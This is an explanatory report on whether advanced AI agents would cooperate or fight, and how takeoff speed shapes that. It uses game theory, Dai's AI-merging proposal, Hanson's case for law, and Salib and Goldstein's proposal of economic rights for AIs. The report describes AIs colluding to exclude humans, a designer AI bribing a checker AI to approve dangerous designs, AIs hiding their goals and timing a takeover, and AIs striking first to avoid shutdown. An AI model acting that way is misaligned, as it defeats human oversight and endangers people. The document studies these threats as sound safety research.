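# Coordination among advanced AI agents and the effect of takeoff speed

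## What coordination and takeoff speed mean

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts on its surroundings with little supervision. AI agents coordinate when they fit their actions to one another's, whether or not anyone else benefits. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, and takeoff speed describes how long that period lasts. Many researchers expect that large numbers of agents will already exist when takeoff happens. They disagree about whether those agents will cooperate and whether a fast takeoff would change that.

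Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, report that groups of AI agents already trade million-dollar assets and recommend actions to commanders in battle. They call the person or organisation an agent acts for its "principal". Two agents can each serve their principals faithfully and still come into conflict because the principals want different things.

### How groups of agents fail

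Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of such groups by what the agents want and whether anyone wants them to cooperate. Miscoordination occurs when agents want the same thing but fail to act together. For example, drivers who all want to get home are safe if everyone drives on the left or everyone drives on the right, but a mixture of the two causes fatal crashes. Wanting the same thing here means sharing a goal, as teammates do when they win or lose together. Two runners who both want the one gold medal are rivals.

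To show the problem in AI systems, Hammond and colleagues gave extra training to two copies of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model. One copy learned the American rule of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other learned an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. In 40 simulated scenes, the pair failed to clear a path 31 times, whereas models without the extra training failed twice. The researchers deliberately taught the models conflicting rules and gave them no chance to agree on a side beforehand, so the result applies to split-second encounters between unfamiliar agents and offers little evidence about agents with time to communicate.

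Conflict occurs when agents with different goals fail to cooperate, even though another possible outcome would have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. It doesn't have to involve violence. Wars and lawsuits usually qualify, and so does overfishing a shared lake until no fish are left. On a smaller scale, an AI assistant might reserve a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. This is convenient for one user, but if every assistant does it, the restaurants fill up with reservations that will mostly be cancelled.

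Collusion is cooperation between agents that harms others or that their principals did not want. For example, German petrol stations began widely adopting price-setting algorithms in 2017. An investigation cited by Hammond and colleagues found that margins then rose by 9% in markets with competing stations, and by 28% where only two stations competed. The algorithms had apparently learned to keep prices up at drivers' expense. The evidence is indirect because it comes from margins rather than an observed agreement, but algorithms that learn from profits can collude without an agreement or any intention to collude. This possibility also worries people who design AI safety measures, because several of those measures rely on one AI to check another.

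When agents share a goal and can communicate, one can announce what it will do and the rest can follow, because none of them has a reason to lie or deviate. Hammond and colleagues therefore expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI improves. They make no such forecast for conflict and collusion, where the agents' goals are themselves the problem and more capable agents may produce worse outcomes.

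### Two games

Much of the argument about AI cooperation runs through two small models from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The better known is the prisoner's dilemma, which two scientists at the RAND Corporation devised around 1950. Each player either cooperates or defects, without knowing what the other will do. The political scientist Robert Axelrod, in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, uses these payoffs, with the player's own listed first:

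| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 5 points and cooperating earns 3. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defecting earns more in both cases, so two players who reason this way get 1 each when they could have had 3. Axelrod's example is two industrial countries with barriers against each other's exports. Both would gain if the barriers came down, but each does better by keeping its own, whatever the other does.

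In the stag hunt, which goes back to a passage in Rousseau, two hunters can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. The philosopher Brian Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, sets the payoffs as follows:

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Player hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Player hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

A hunter has no reason to betray a partner who is hunting stag, because a shared stag is worth 4 and a hare only 3, but may doubt that the partner will keep to the stag. If *p* is the chance that the partner does, hunting stag earns 4*p* on average, which beats the certain 3 only when *p* is above three quarters. A hunter who thinks the odds are even should therefore take the hare. Hunting stag together and hunting hares are both equilibria, meaning that neither player gains by changing course alone, so a pair that has settled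 on hares can stay there indefinitely although both would prefer the stag.

Coordination gets harder as the group grows. Suppose the hunt needs four people and each of a hunter's three partners is 90% reliable, independently of the others. All three will then hold their posts only about 73% of the time, which is already below the threshold. Skyrms finds the same point in David Hume, who thought that two neighbours could easily agree to drain a meadow but a thousand could not.

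Whether two agents are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma depends on details of their situation. Skyrms (2009), in *Evolution and the Social Contract*, illustrates this with two men in a rowboat. If they sit side by side with one oar each, they are in a stag hunt, because a man who rows alone only turns the boat in circles. If they sit one behind the other, each with a full set of oars, and a hot dinner is waiting on the far shore, cooperation is easy because each will row even if the other doesn't. Without the dinner, the same seating becomes a prisoner's dilemma, because each would like the boat to move but would rather leave the rowing to the other. A shock, meaning a sudden change in a group's circumstances such as an outage, a crisis or the arrival of a much stronger newcomer, can also change which game the agents are playing.

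The games also have different outcomes when one player moves first and the other can see the move. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) explains that in the stag hunt, both players will then hunt the stag, because the first knows the second will follow. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, both players still defect. The second player gains by defecting even if the first has cooperated, so the first has no reason to cooperate.

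Repeating a prisoner's dilemma helps because a player who defects today can expect the other to retaliate tomorrow, and the future losses may outweigh today's gain. Axelrod adds that the players must not know which round is the last. If they do, neither has a reason to cooperate in that round. Cooperating in the round before it then can't secure any later cooperation, so neither has a reason to cooperate in that round either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Even without a known end, repetition does not guarantee cooperation. Skyrms showed that when the players care enough about later rounds, a repeated prisoner's dilemma turns into a stag hunt, in which mutual cooperation and mutual defection can both last, so the players still need some reason to trust each other.

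AI agents might coordinate through norms, which are shared rules of conduct that members of a group expect one another to follow, often under threat of sanctions. They might also use binding agreements, but these face what political scientists call a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to conflict fails because one side will later have reason to break it. Growth in AI ability can worsen this problem, because an agent that expects to be far stronger than its partner next month has less to fear from the partner's retaliation, and the partner can see that.

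### What takeoff speed covers

Takeoff speed is separate from what researchers call timelines, meaning how soon advanced AI arrives. Someone can expect human-level AI next year followed by slow improvement, or in thirty years followed by a few weeks of rapid improvement. A textbook by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, divides takeoff into speed, continuity, homogeneity and polarity, which writers often conflate.

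Takeoff speed, in the plain sense, is how long a takeoff lasts. *Superintelligence 6*, a guide to part of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, gives his categories as slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes to days). The debate has since moved to shorter spans, and in this report "fast" means days to months and "slow" or "gradual" means years or more. In Bostrom's model, the rate at which intelligence improves equals the effort going into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it. Once AI systems supply much of that effort, each improvement in them adds to the effort available for the next. If the difficulty does not rise to match, progress becomes self-reinforcing, a process known as an intelligence explosion.

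Other writers measure takeoff by its effect on the economy. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* discusses a definition by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff by this definition would be an economic upheaval.

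Continuity describes whether AI capabilities grow smoothly or in jumps. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project to map the arguments about AI risk, defines a discontinuity as a very large and very sudden jump in capabilities, well off the earlier trend. Continuous progress can still take AI from human level to far beyond it within a year, so "slow takeoff" is a misleading name for it.

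Polarity describes how many parties hold decisive power. A world is unipolar if a single AI, or a group acting as one, holds it, and multipolar if several do. A multipolar world can become unipolar if one party gains a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to overpower all rivals.

Homogeneity is how similar the AIs in use are in design, training and goals, regardless of how many there are. A million copies of one model are very uniform, while three systems from rival laboratories may have little in common.

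People who have thought about takeoff for years expect different combinations of these properties. According to *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, expects an intelligence explosion, a discontinuity and concentrated power. Christiano also expects an explosion, but without a discontinuity and with capabilities spread among many systems. The economist Robin Hanson expects neither an explosion nor a discontinuity, but he does expect an economy that doubles every few weeks or months and includes many AIs.

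Scenarios of AI takeover pull the properties apart further. In a takeover, AI systems with goals that people would reject come to make the most consequential decisions about the future. Sorting seven well-known scenarios by the growth of capabilities and by the number of AIs that take over gives this picture:

| Scenario | Growth of capabilities | AIs that take over |
|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | Sudden jump | One |
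| Flash economy | Sudden jump | Several |
| What failure looks like, part 1 | Incremental | Many |
| What failure looks like, part 2 | Incremental | Many |
| Another (outer) alignment failure story | Incremental | Many |
| Production web | Incremental | Many |
| Soft takeoff leads to decisive strategic advantage | Incremental | One |

In the classic brain in a box story, familiar from Bostrom's book, one system rapidly becomes superintelligent in a world much like today's. In the flash economy, a scenario from the AI researcher Andrew Critch, the jump takes several months, long enough for the breakthrough to spread. Several superintelligent systems then divide the Earth and the space above it into conical sectors to avoid fighting. The last scenario in the table, by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, begins with many AIs and has no jump. One of them buys more hardware, puts more into improving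 itself and pulls ahead until it can defeat all opposition.

The four remaining scenarios are slow and stay multipolar, and they differ mostly in how humans lose control. In both parts of Christiano's *What failure looks like*, people delegate more and more to AI systems. In the first part, there is no single moment when the systems seize control. In the second, a shock such as a war or a cyberattack sets off a chain of automation failures, after which nobody can remove the systems that end up in control. In his *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, AIs learn to control the sensors and reports that people use to judge them. In Critch's production web, AIs maximise output until they have used up the water and oxygen that humans need.

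A story in every corner of the table shows only that each combination is conceivable, not that it is likely. The label "sudden jump" mixes short duration with discontinuity. The sorting also doesn't specify homogeneity, which could matter a good deal. If the systems in the second part of *What failure looks like* happened to have similar goals, they could pool their resources and take control while each was still weaker.

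Researchers disagree about how the agents in such a world would treat one another. Some expect advanced AIs to act almost as one agent at any takeoff speed, either because they will be so alike or because they will merge. In a merger, two AIs replace themselves with one agent that pursues an agreed mixture of their goals. Others think that gradual growth gives AIs of comparable strength the time and the reason to develop trade, law and norms. A more pessimistic group accepts that growth will be gradual and that there will be many AIs, but expects conflict as power shifts and agreements fail. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) treats cooperation as a set of distinct skills, including understanding others and making credible commitments, that researchers have to build deliberately.

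## The view that advanced AIs will act almost as one agent

Some researchers expect advanced AIs to coordinate so much better than people that it will hardly matter how many of them there are. A fast takeoff might begin with one leading system and a slow one with dozens of rivals, but these researchers expect both to end with a single agent in charge, or a group that behaves like one. On this view, people could not stay safe by setting AIs against each other, because the AIs would make a deal that left people out.

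*AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) states this view most bluntly. Yudkowsky thinks that if 20 superintelligences with different goals shared a world with humanity, they would naturally cooperate with one another and leave humans out. In his view, humans could not take part because they could not reliably predict what such systems would do by reading their code. He adds that any group of sufficiently intelligent agents "can probably behave as a single agent", even if people try to play them off against each other. The most detailed account of how they might do so is that they would merge.

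### Merging

The computer engineer Wei Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compares two ways for companies to work together. If they trade, they have to haggle and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. If they merge, they avoid some of these costs but take on the permanent cost of keeping managers and staff working for the owners instead of themselves. Dai suggested that AIs could merge without that last cost.

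He assumes that each AI has a utility function, which gives every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the AI prefers. The two AIs agree on a weighted average of their utility functions. They then build a third AI to maximise that average, and each checks the design during construction. Once both are satisfied, they hand over all their information and physical assets to the new AI. Neither has to watch the other afterwards, because the old AIs no longer control anything. Dai thought it much easier to check a new AI while building it than to prove what code an existing AI is running.

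Suppose two equally strong AIs each control half of the world's resources. A war would destroy 20% of the total, and each AI would have an even chance of winning the rest. Fighting is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to each on average, while an equal merger is worth 0.5, so both prefer to merge.

The two AIs could also avoid the war by tossing a coin for everything. But the loser would have nothing, and if it still had its weapons it would do better to start the war, since fighting is worth 0.4. Both AIs can foresee this, so the toss would not settle the dispute. A merger avoids this commitment problem because, once the handover is complete, no separate party is left to break the deal.

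Equal weights don't guarantee an equal split, however. Suppose one AI cares only about paperclips and the other only about staples, and each values its millionth as much as its first. If the merged AI spends a share *x* of its resources on paperclips, its score is 0.5*x* + 0.5(1 − *x*), which is 0.5 for any *x*. If one product took even slightly fewer resources to make, the merged AI would make only that one. One remedy is for the merged AI to draw its weights at random at the start, so that each parent has an even chance of getting everything. To an AI that values every paperclip equally, this is as good as a guaranteed half. The problem disappears if each parent values each additional unit less than the last. For example, if each parent's utility is the square root of its share, the average is highest at an even split, so the merged AI chooses that without a lottery.

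The merging agents may also disagree about facts. Dai proposed averaging their beliefs along with their utilities. Andrew Critch later argued that agents with different beliefs would prefer to bet, each accepting less weight for its goals if its predictions fail in return for more if they succeed. The merged agent would then gradually give more weight to the goals of whichever original agent had predicted better.

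Because the same reasoning applies to any pair, Dai suggested that a whole society of AIs might merge voluntarily into a singleton, a single agent with no rivals. Minds that can't merge in this way but can modify themselves might adopt a common utility function, with a trusted third party verifying the change. He noticed that this second process could stop at two blocs, because no third party would be left to verify the last merger.

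Dai later argued in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019) that if AIs can merge easily, they won't need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so humans can't count on those laws to protect them too, as Robin Hanson had hoped they could. This reasoning doesn't depend on how long the takeoff lasts, since a slow takeoff would only increase the number of AIs that merge.

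*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo et al., 2025) describes such a merger in a fictional scenario. The leading American AI and its Chinese rival, both with goals their developers never intended, help negotiate a peace treaty in 2029. Under the treaty, both countries replace their AIs with Consensus-1, a successor that the two AIs designed together. Consensus-1 serves the AIs that designed it, though officials believe it will serve both nations.

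A later scenario, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), depicts a much harder handover. Three AIs agree to divide up outer space and to build a new AI that will enforce the division. The three go on existing, so this is less than a full merger. The enforcer must run on most of the world's AI chips, which requires new chips that can run nothing else, and making enough of them takes nearly a year. In the meantime, governments shut down about 90% of the computing power used for AI and ban further AI development, and the deal could collapse at any point.

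Both scenarios are fiction and can't show that AIs would merge. But the second exposes a gap in Dai's account, in which the assets are transferred in one step. If the transfer takes months and AI is improving quickly, one party could pull far ahead before the transfer is complete and no longer have a reason to finish it. The AIs in the scenario avoid this because the treaty halts the takeoff, so takeoff speed may matter to merging after all.

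### What could prevent a merger

Current AI models are neural networks, made of billions of numbers adjusted during training. Nobody writes a utility function into them, and it may be impossible to extract one. If an AI's preferences are scattered through the whole network, two AIs merging their utility functions is not much more realistic than two people doing so.

Dai has answered that the AIs wouldn't need to write their preferences down as a formula. They could find the parts of each network that encode them and build a successor that maximises a weighted mix of the outputs. If some AIs were too tangled for this, others with cleaner designs could merge and outcompete them. This is troubling because it would give AIs with simple goals, such as making paperclips, an advantage over AIs that had absorbed anything as complicated as human values.

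Merging also requires each side to verify what the other is building. In principle, AIs could do this, and make binding promises more generally, by inspecting each other's code. But a neural network's behaviour comes from its trained weights rather than its code, and nobody can yet read those weights well enough to tell what it will do. Critics compare the idea to people trying to cooperate by looking at each other's brain scans. Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, expects the first very powerful AIs to be so messy that they will have to judge each other by behaviour, using much the same tools as humans. He accepts that reasoning about code could matter in the long run but doubts that it will drive early cooperation.

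In some ways, AIs could find it harder than people do to trust each other. A person who breaks an agreement has a body that others can find and punish, but software may be able to copy itself to another country. An AI entering a merger would have to know that its partner had handed over everything and kept no hidden copy.

Even if agreements could be enforced perfectly, the AIs would still have to agree on the weights. In the example above, any division that gives each AI more than 0.4 is better for both than war, so the first AI's share could be anything between 0.4 and 0.6. Each would prefer the end of that range that favors it, and might try to get it by vowing to fight if it gets less. If both vow to hold out for 0.55, they go to war, even though each would be better off accepting 0.45 than fighting.

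Overconfidence makes agreement harder still. If each AI believes it has a 70% chance of winning, each values the war at 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. Together they want more than the whole, so no division can satisfy them. More capable AIs might be better at agreeing on the odds, but they would still have to choose among the divisions that beat war, and there is no generally accepted rule for doing so. It is hard even to distinguish bargaining from extortion. In the AI Futures Project scenario, the AI that represents the United States and its allies would probably win an all-out conflict, yet it settles for a quarter of space. Its two opponents can demand more than their strength would justify because they know it wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause.

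Corrigible AIs, which let people shut them down or change how they work, face a further obstacle to merging. Suppose a corrigible AI wants to merge with one that isn't. If humans can correct the successor, the second AI has given its resources to something humans can redirect. If they can't, the corrigible AI has helped to end human control. Dai raised this in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* as a worry about safety methods, because corrigible AIs might lose out to rivals that are free to merge. But the same obstacle blocks merging for as long as the strongest AIs remain corrigible. Which effect matters more depends on how large an advantage merging brings, and nobody has measured that.

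Dai also has a more general argument that doesn't depend on merging. Engineers can try out far more kinds of mind than evolution did, and some of those minds will be much better at coordination than humans. Developers will look for them because coordination is useful, and they have already begun. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* predicts that models will learn in training to launch and direct copies of themselves, replacing the fixed roles that programmers often assign today. Developers have a strong incentive to pursue this, since a team of agents outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on a research test run by the AI company Anthropic.

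Anthropic also found that coordination became much harder when the agents in a swarm depended on one another's work, as they do in a large software project. The agents in all this work are on the same side, so improvement here is progress against miscoordination but doesn't show that agents with different goals would make peace. Cooperation also isn't always the winning strategy, as the prisoner's dilemma shows. Dai replies that he expects AIs to cooperate through mechanisms that make cooperation mutual, which again raises the difficulty of verification.

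### Near-identical AIs

AIs might not need to merge if they were nearly the same to begin with. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger argued in 2020 that the AIs in use during takeoff would probably be very similar. Training an advanced model costs far more than running it, so whoever trains the first one can afford to run many copies. Most other organisations will find it cheaper to buy access than train their own. Competitors, such as governments that don't want to rely on a foreign system, will copy a method that has already worked, because a failed training run is so expensive. Developers will then use the first AIs to help build the next generation, which will tend to inherit their characteristics. By the time less cautious groups can build an equivalent of the first advanced AI, the leading systems will be far more advanced.

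Advanced AIs could act almost as one agent at any takeoff speed. Hubinger thought it quite plausible that takeoff would be slow and involve many organisations, and that their AIs would still be basically alike. He concluded that similar AIs would cooperate easily, so disasters caused by failed bargaining between them were relatively unlikely. He also concluded that if the first advanced AI was secretly pursuing its own goals, the others probably would be too, and they could all wait for the same moment to act, in which case people would get no early warning from a single AI that moved too soon.

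Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, asked in what ways the AIs would be similar. He expected them to share basic algorithms but to be trained further for different jobs, and he thought this further training would strongly affect their goals. Hubinger replied that once a model is general enough, further training mostly directs it toward a task and leaves its underlying goals unchanged.

Shah also thought the argument proved too much, since humans have very similar brains and still fight and fail to agree. Even two identical AIs could conflict if their preferences were indexical, meaning they refer to whoever holds them. Two copies that each want "resources for me" are rivals, even though their preferences are worded identically.

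Hubinger accepted that AIs serving different people would have some preferences of this kind, but he still expected them to be much more alike than humans are. He also thought the most dangerous negotiations, between AIs that served humans and AIs that didn't, would not happen because the two kinds would not exist at the same time. A footnote to *AI 2027* adds a reason why copies of one model might not compete among themselves. Developers start and stop copies constantly, and a copy that resisted being stopped would get in the way of the work. The copies in the story therefore don't mind being shut down, although the collective does try to preserve itself. This is plausible for copies that one company runs on one project, but less so for copies that work for competing customers. A later section covers experiments on identical agents that test some of these claims directly.

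Hubinger and Shah also disagreed about early warnings. Shah pointed out that an AI might try to deceive people but do it badly, or might gamble on a poor plan because its developers were about to replace it. Hubinger answered that the AI would have little reason to gamble if its replacement had similar goals. Much of the dispute was about what counts as a warning. Shah included deception that researchers caught in the laboratory, while Hubinger meant obvious harm from an AI already in use.

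They still disagreed somewhat after clearing this up. Shah gave rough odds for several kinds of warning, assuming that progress was smooth and that nobody had solved the problem by the time AIs could do the harm in question. He put 90% on an AI deliberately doing something comparable to a crime such as embezzlement, 60% on a major incident such as blowing up a building, and 20% on a failed attempt to take over the world. He accepted that the first serious takeover attempt might succeed, since AIs could keep quiet until enough of them were ready to act, but he expected smaller deceptions to come to light well before that.

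Hubinger predicted that most organisations would buy access to someone else's model. This describes ordinary businesses better than the companies leading AI development. At the start of 2026, the AI Futures Project saw a few companies competing for the lead and expected this to produce a wider variety of powerful AIs, each with its own tendencies. Copies of each model may be as alike as Hubinger expected, but that similarity doesn't explain why models from rival companies would cooperate.

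### Cooperation against outsiders

Several safety proposals use one AI to check another's work. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* describes how this could fail even if the two AIs have nothing in common. Suppose an AI with the secret goal of making staples designs tiny machines for its human users, and an AI with the secret goal of making paperclips checks the designs. The designer could commit to giving half the universe to any checker that approves its designs. A checker intelligent enough to verify that commitment would have a reason to approve a dangerous design. The designer could also hide the code for a new superintelligence in the design, written so that the checker can see that it will divide the universe between them, while the humans would see only that the design had passed.

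In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano replies that developers can train many versions of a checker and keep adjusting it towards whatever finds the most convincing faults in other AIs' proposals, so realistic schemes don't have to rely on what the checker wants. A checker that let faults through would score badly, and training would change it. Yudkowsky therefore has to show both that the AIs would want to collude and that this kind of training would fail to produce a working check. The training depends on people being able to recognise a good objection. It also matters how alike the AIs are and how freely they can communicate, both of which developers can control to some degree by giving the checker different training and no private channel to the designer.

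AIs could also exclude humans from power without fully cooperating with each other. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) responds to a book from the Foresight Institute, a technology think tank, that expresses hope that a variety of AIs would check each other's power as the branches of the American government do. The post points out that AIs could maintain such checks among themselves and still rule humans as an unchecked government.

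Kokotajlo offers several analogies for this view. A tiger that seizes a child is probably baffled when a band of hunter-gatherers attacks it, risking their own lives even though the child is already dead. Hunter-gatherers who raid a farming village may be just as surprised when neighbouring villages send professional soldiers after them. The European empires fought each other constantly, yet they divided much of Africa and Asia more or less peacefully. Kokotajlo imagines a Native American optimist who expects the laws that keep the peace among Europeans to protect him too, and is disastrously wrong. AIs might likewise compete fiercely, and even fight, but still leave humans out of any deal they reach.

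These cases cast doubt on the idea that rivalry between powerful groups protects anyone weaker, but they are much weaker evidence that AIs will act as one agent. The Europeans kept fighting each other, and a reader who replied to Kokotajlo noted that better coordination had not brought these groups peace among themselves. The same reader suggested that larger societies may face harder coordination problems, which could also be true of AIs. Kokotajlo also chose cases in which the better-coordinated side won, and three or four such cases can't show how often that happens. However, the point about rivalry may be all that matters for human safety. If AIs can agree to exclude humans while still competing over everything else, a world with many AIs could be as dangerous as a world with one.

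### Whether people would see it coming

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett accepts that AIs may eventually coordinate far better than people, but he objects to assuming that this ability will arrive all at once. Current AIs can't merge in Dai's sense. Engineers can combine models by averaging their parameters, but this doesn't reliably produce an agent that pursues a mixture of two sets of goals. Barnett expects the ability to coordinate to develop gradually and to differ from one AI to another. Power would then concentrate gradually, and people would notice the harm before it became extreme and could pull back if it looked too great.

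He also thinks that humans will hand over control of the world when AIs are only modestly better than people at coordinating. A perfectly united bloc of AIs would be a later problem, which smarter successors could deal with. Until then, he expects AIs of varying strength to do better through law and compromise than through war. He put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover in the next 50 years at perhaps 10%.

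Dai replied that a gradual start doesn't prevent AIs from eventually acting as one agent. He also doubted that the problem could be left to successors, because it may have no solution once humans have given up control. Barnett thought it better to become more intelligent before tackling a problem that may never arise. Dai answered that it matters who becomes more intelligent, and that he would rather improve human intelligence while holding off on AI.

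Hubinger's worry about AIs that wait for the right moment also applies here, because an ability can grow steadily but unnoticed if the AIs that have it gain by hiding it. Barnett's case, unlike Dai's, depends on takeoff speed. Dai asked whether the 50 years in Barnett's estimate were calendar years or years as experienced by AIs that think much faster than people. If AIs went from slightly better than humans at coordinating to almost perfect over 20 years, governments would have time to notice and respond. If the same change took three weeks, it could be just as gradual from the AIs' point of view but finish before governments could respond.

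## The view that gradual growth lets AIs settle into trade, law and norms

Barnett expects AIs to do better through compromise than through war, drawing on an older argument from economics. If AI abilities grow over years and spread among many systems, then for a long time no AI will be able to overpower all the others. Each will want things the others can supply and have something to lose in a fight, so it will do better by trading and following shared rules. This doesn't require AIs to be kind or to share human goals. Companies mostly honor contracts even with rivals they want to see fail, and AIs might do the same.

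### Hanson's case for law

Hanson wrote *Prefer Law to Values* after a workshop where most of the experts agreed that future robots, his term for AIs of any kind, must have the right values. He thought they had missed the larger point. He argued that someone who had to move to another country would look for a place where they could earn a living, buy what they wanted cheaply and not worry much about robbery or murder, rather than choose by a survey of citizens' values.

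Until AIs are vastly more capable than people, Hanson wants them to be as capable as possible, provided they obey the law, because that will make them good trading partners. Once AIs are vastly more capable, people will have little work to offer. Like retirees choosing a country to live in, they will live on what they own and mainly need the AIs to respect their property. Hanson thinks people could prosper for a long time if the AIs kept the peace with them under the same law the AIs used among themselves. Even a small share of such a rich economy would be enough to live on comfortably.

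Many readers objected that the AIs would kill everyone. In his reply, *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, Hanson points out that most people could already rob or kill some minority if they all agreed to do it. Workers could do this to retirees, for example, and save the cost of supporting them. But it would be hard to organise. Retirees are other people's parents, customers and neighbours, so they would hear of the plan early and could fight back or propose a different victim. Success would also make the next robbery easier to organise, and anyone who had joined the first would have to worry about being the target of the second.

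AIs would have reason to protect property that isn't their own. An AI with savings wants them to be safe from other AIs. If the AIs jointly seized everything that humans owned, each would learn that a strong majority can take a weak group's property, and each would have to spend more on guarding its own. AIs also become obsolete quickly, so an AI that expects newer systems to overtake it has an interest in rules that protect owners who can no longer compete. And if AIs are much better than people at making money, they can become far richer than people without stealing.

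*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a blog post that examines Hanson's claim, explains how law could survive among agents with no sympathy for one another. The members of a large group commit to siding with the victim whenever a stronger party attacks a weaker one. Anyone who wants to overturn this arrangement has to recruit a majority in secret, and everyone they approach has a reason to report them. The post leaves open how much of the present peace comes from this mechanism and how much from empathy. The behavior of sociopaths doesn't settle the question, because they live among people who feel empathy and would punish them.

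Secret recruitment is hard only when the plotters need many recruits. If three AIs have as much power as everyone else combined, a plot needs only three members, and an AI stronger than all the others together needs no allies. The argument therefore favors slow takeoff. Hanson expects peace only if AIs gain power "gradually and peacefully", obey the law at every step and remain well integrated into society.

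### How repeated dealings support cooperation

Two agents that deal with each other often can enforce a bargain without a court. Suppose they play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and each cooperates until the other defects, then defects in every later round. Let *T* be the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, *R* the payoff when both cooperate and *P* the payoff when both defect. Let *d* be the chance, after each round, that there will be another.

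An agent that always cooperates can expect a total of *R*/(1 − *d*). An agent that defects gets *T* once and *P* in every later round, for an expected total of *T* + *dP*/(1 − *d*). Cooperating is at least as good when

*d* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

With Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. If the chance of another round is 0.5, both choices are worth 6. If it is 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting 14.

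Even a fast takeoff could meet this condition. Two AIs that deal with each other every hour for a 30-day month have 720 rounds. If they expect about that many but don't know which will be the last, the chance of another round is about 0.9986. If they expect only one day of dealings, it is still about 0.96. Software can make deals much more often than once an hour, so a short takeoff doesn't by itself prevent cooperation.

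However, the calculation assumes that the victim of a defection can retaliate in later rounds. If one agent can permanently disable the other in a single move, the threat of retaliation no longer deters it.

### Economic rights for AIs

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) builds a model around such a move, with humans and AIs whose goals differ and whose strength is roughly comparable. Under current law, an AI is property, and its owner may shut it down or retrain it at will. The AI therefore has a reason to disable humans before they can do this, and humans have a reason to act before the AI does. The model uses the payoffs from Axelrod's prisoner's dilemma multiplied by a thousand, with attacking in place of defecting. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, though they would each get 3,000 if neither attacked.

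Salib and Goldstein propose to change this by letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue those who damage it. They don't suggest a contract in which each side promises not to attack, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. They have in mind ordinary deals that a court can enforce, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it likes. Each completed deal earns both sides 3 points, and they can trade again for as long as neither attacks. The player's own payoffs are then as follows:

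| | Other trades | Other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Player trades** | 3 per deal, for as long as trade lasts | 0 |
| **Player attacks** | 5,000, then the game ends | 1,000, then the game ends |

It takes 1,667 deals, or about 69 days at one deal an hour, for trade to earn more than the 5,000 points available from an attack. If a takeoff lasted a month and left one side with no further reason to trade, the 720 deals made in that time would earn only 2,160 points. A month is therefore too short here, though it left plenty of room for cooperation in the ordinary repeated game.

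Trading faster doesn't necessarily help keep the peace. If the two sides made a deal every minute instead of every hour, but each deal was worth a sixtieth as much, they would earn no more in a month than before. In the ordinary repeated game, splitting the same trade into smaller deals makes cooperation safer because there is less to gain by cheating on any one of them. But an attacker gains everything the other side owns, however small the deals are. Peace during a fast takeoff therefore requires the value of trade to rise quickly as well. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, which also argues for giving AIs property and contract rights, suggests that AI workers could bring as much progress by 2100 as the world saw between 1800 and 1975. That would be rapid by historical standards but would add little in any one month.

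Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the lower weight an agent gives to later gains, and say that including it would generally just mean more deals were needed. With their numbers, this is true only for very patient agents, and for others no number of deals is enough. If each deal counts for a fraction *d* of the one before it, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − *d*), which is more than 5,000 only when *d* is above 0.9994. The same threshold applies if *d* is the chance that trade continues, and it is far stricter than the 0.5 in the ordinary repeated game.

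Even when trade is worth more than attacking, peace isn't guaranteed. Salib and Goldstein recognise that the game is then a stag hunt, in which a side that expects an attack should still attack. Suppose the other side will either trade throughout or attack at once. If peaceful trade is worth 5,001 points in total, a side should trade only if it is 99.9% sure that the other will too. It needs to be 50% sure if trade is worth 6,000 points, which takes 2,000 deals, and about 17% sure if trade is worth 10,000. A longer expected period of trade therefore reduces how much trust each side needs.

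To build that trust, Salib and Goldstein would grant the rights early, while AIs are still too weak to be a threat. Humans would be giving up labor they could have taken for free, which would be a credible sign that they intended to trade.

The payoffs in the model are illustrative, so 69 days is not a forecast. The evidence that trade discourages violence comes from human societies. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding less religious violence today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading with each other. In a randomised experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. A review of research on trade between countries found that about twice as many studies linked trade to peace as to conflict. These results support the basic idea, but none of the groups could expect to become vastly more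 capable than the others within a few months.

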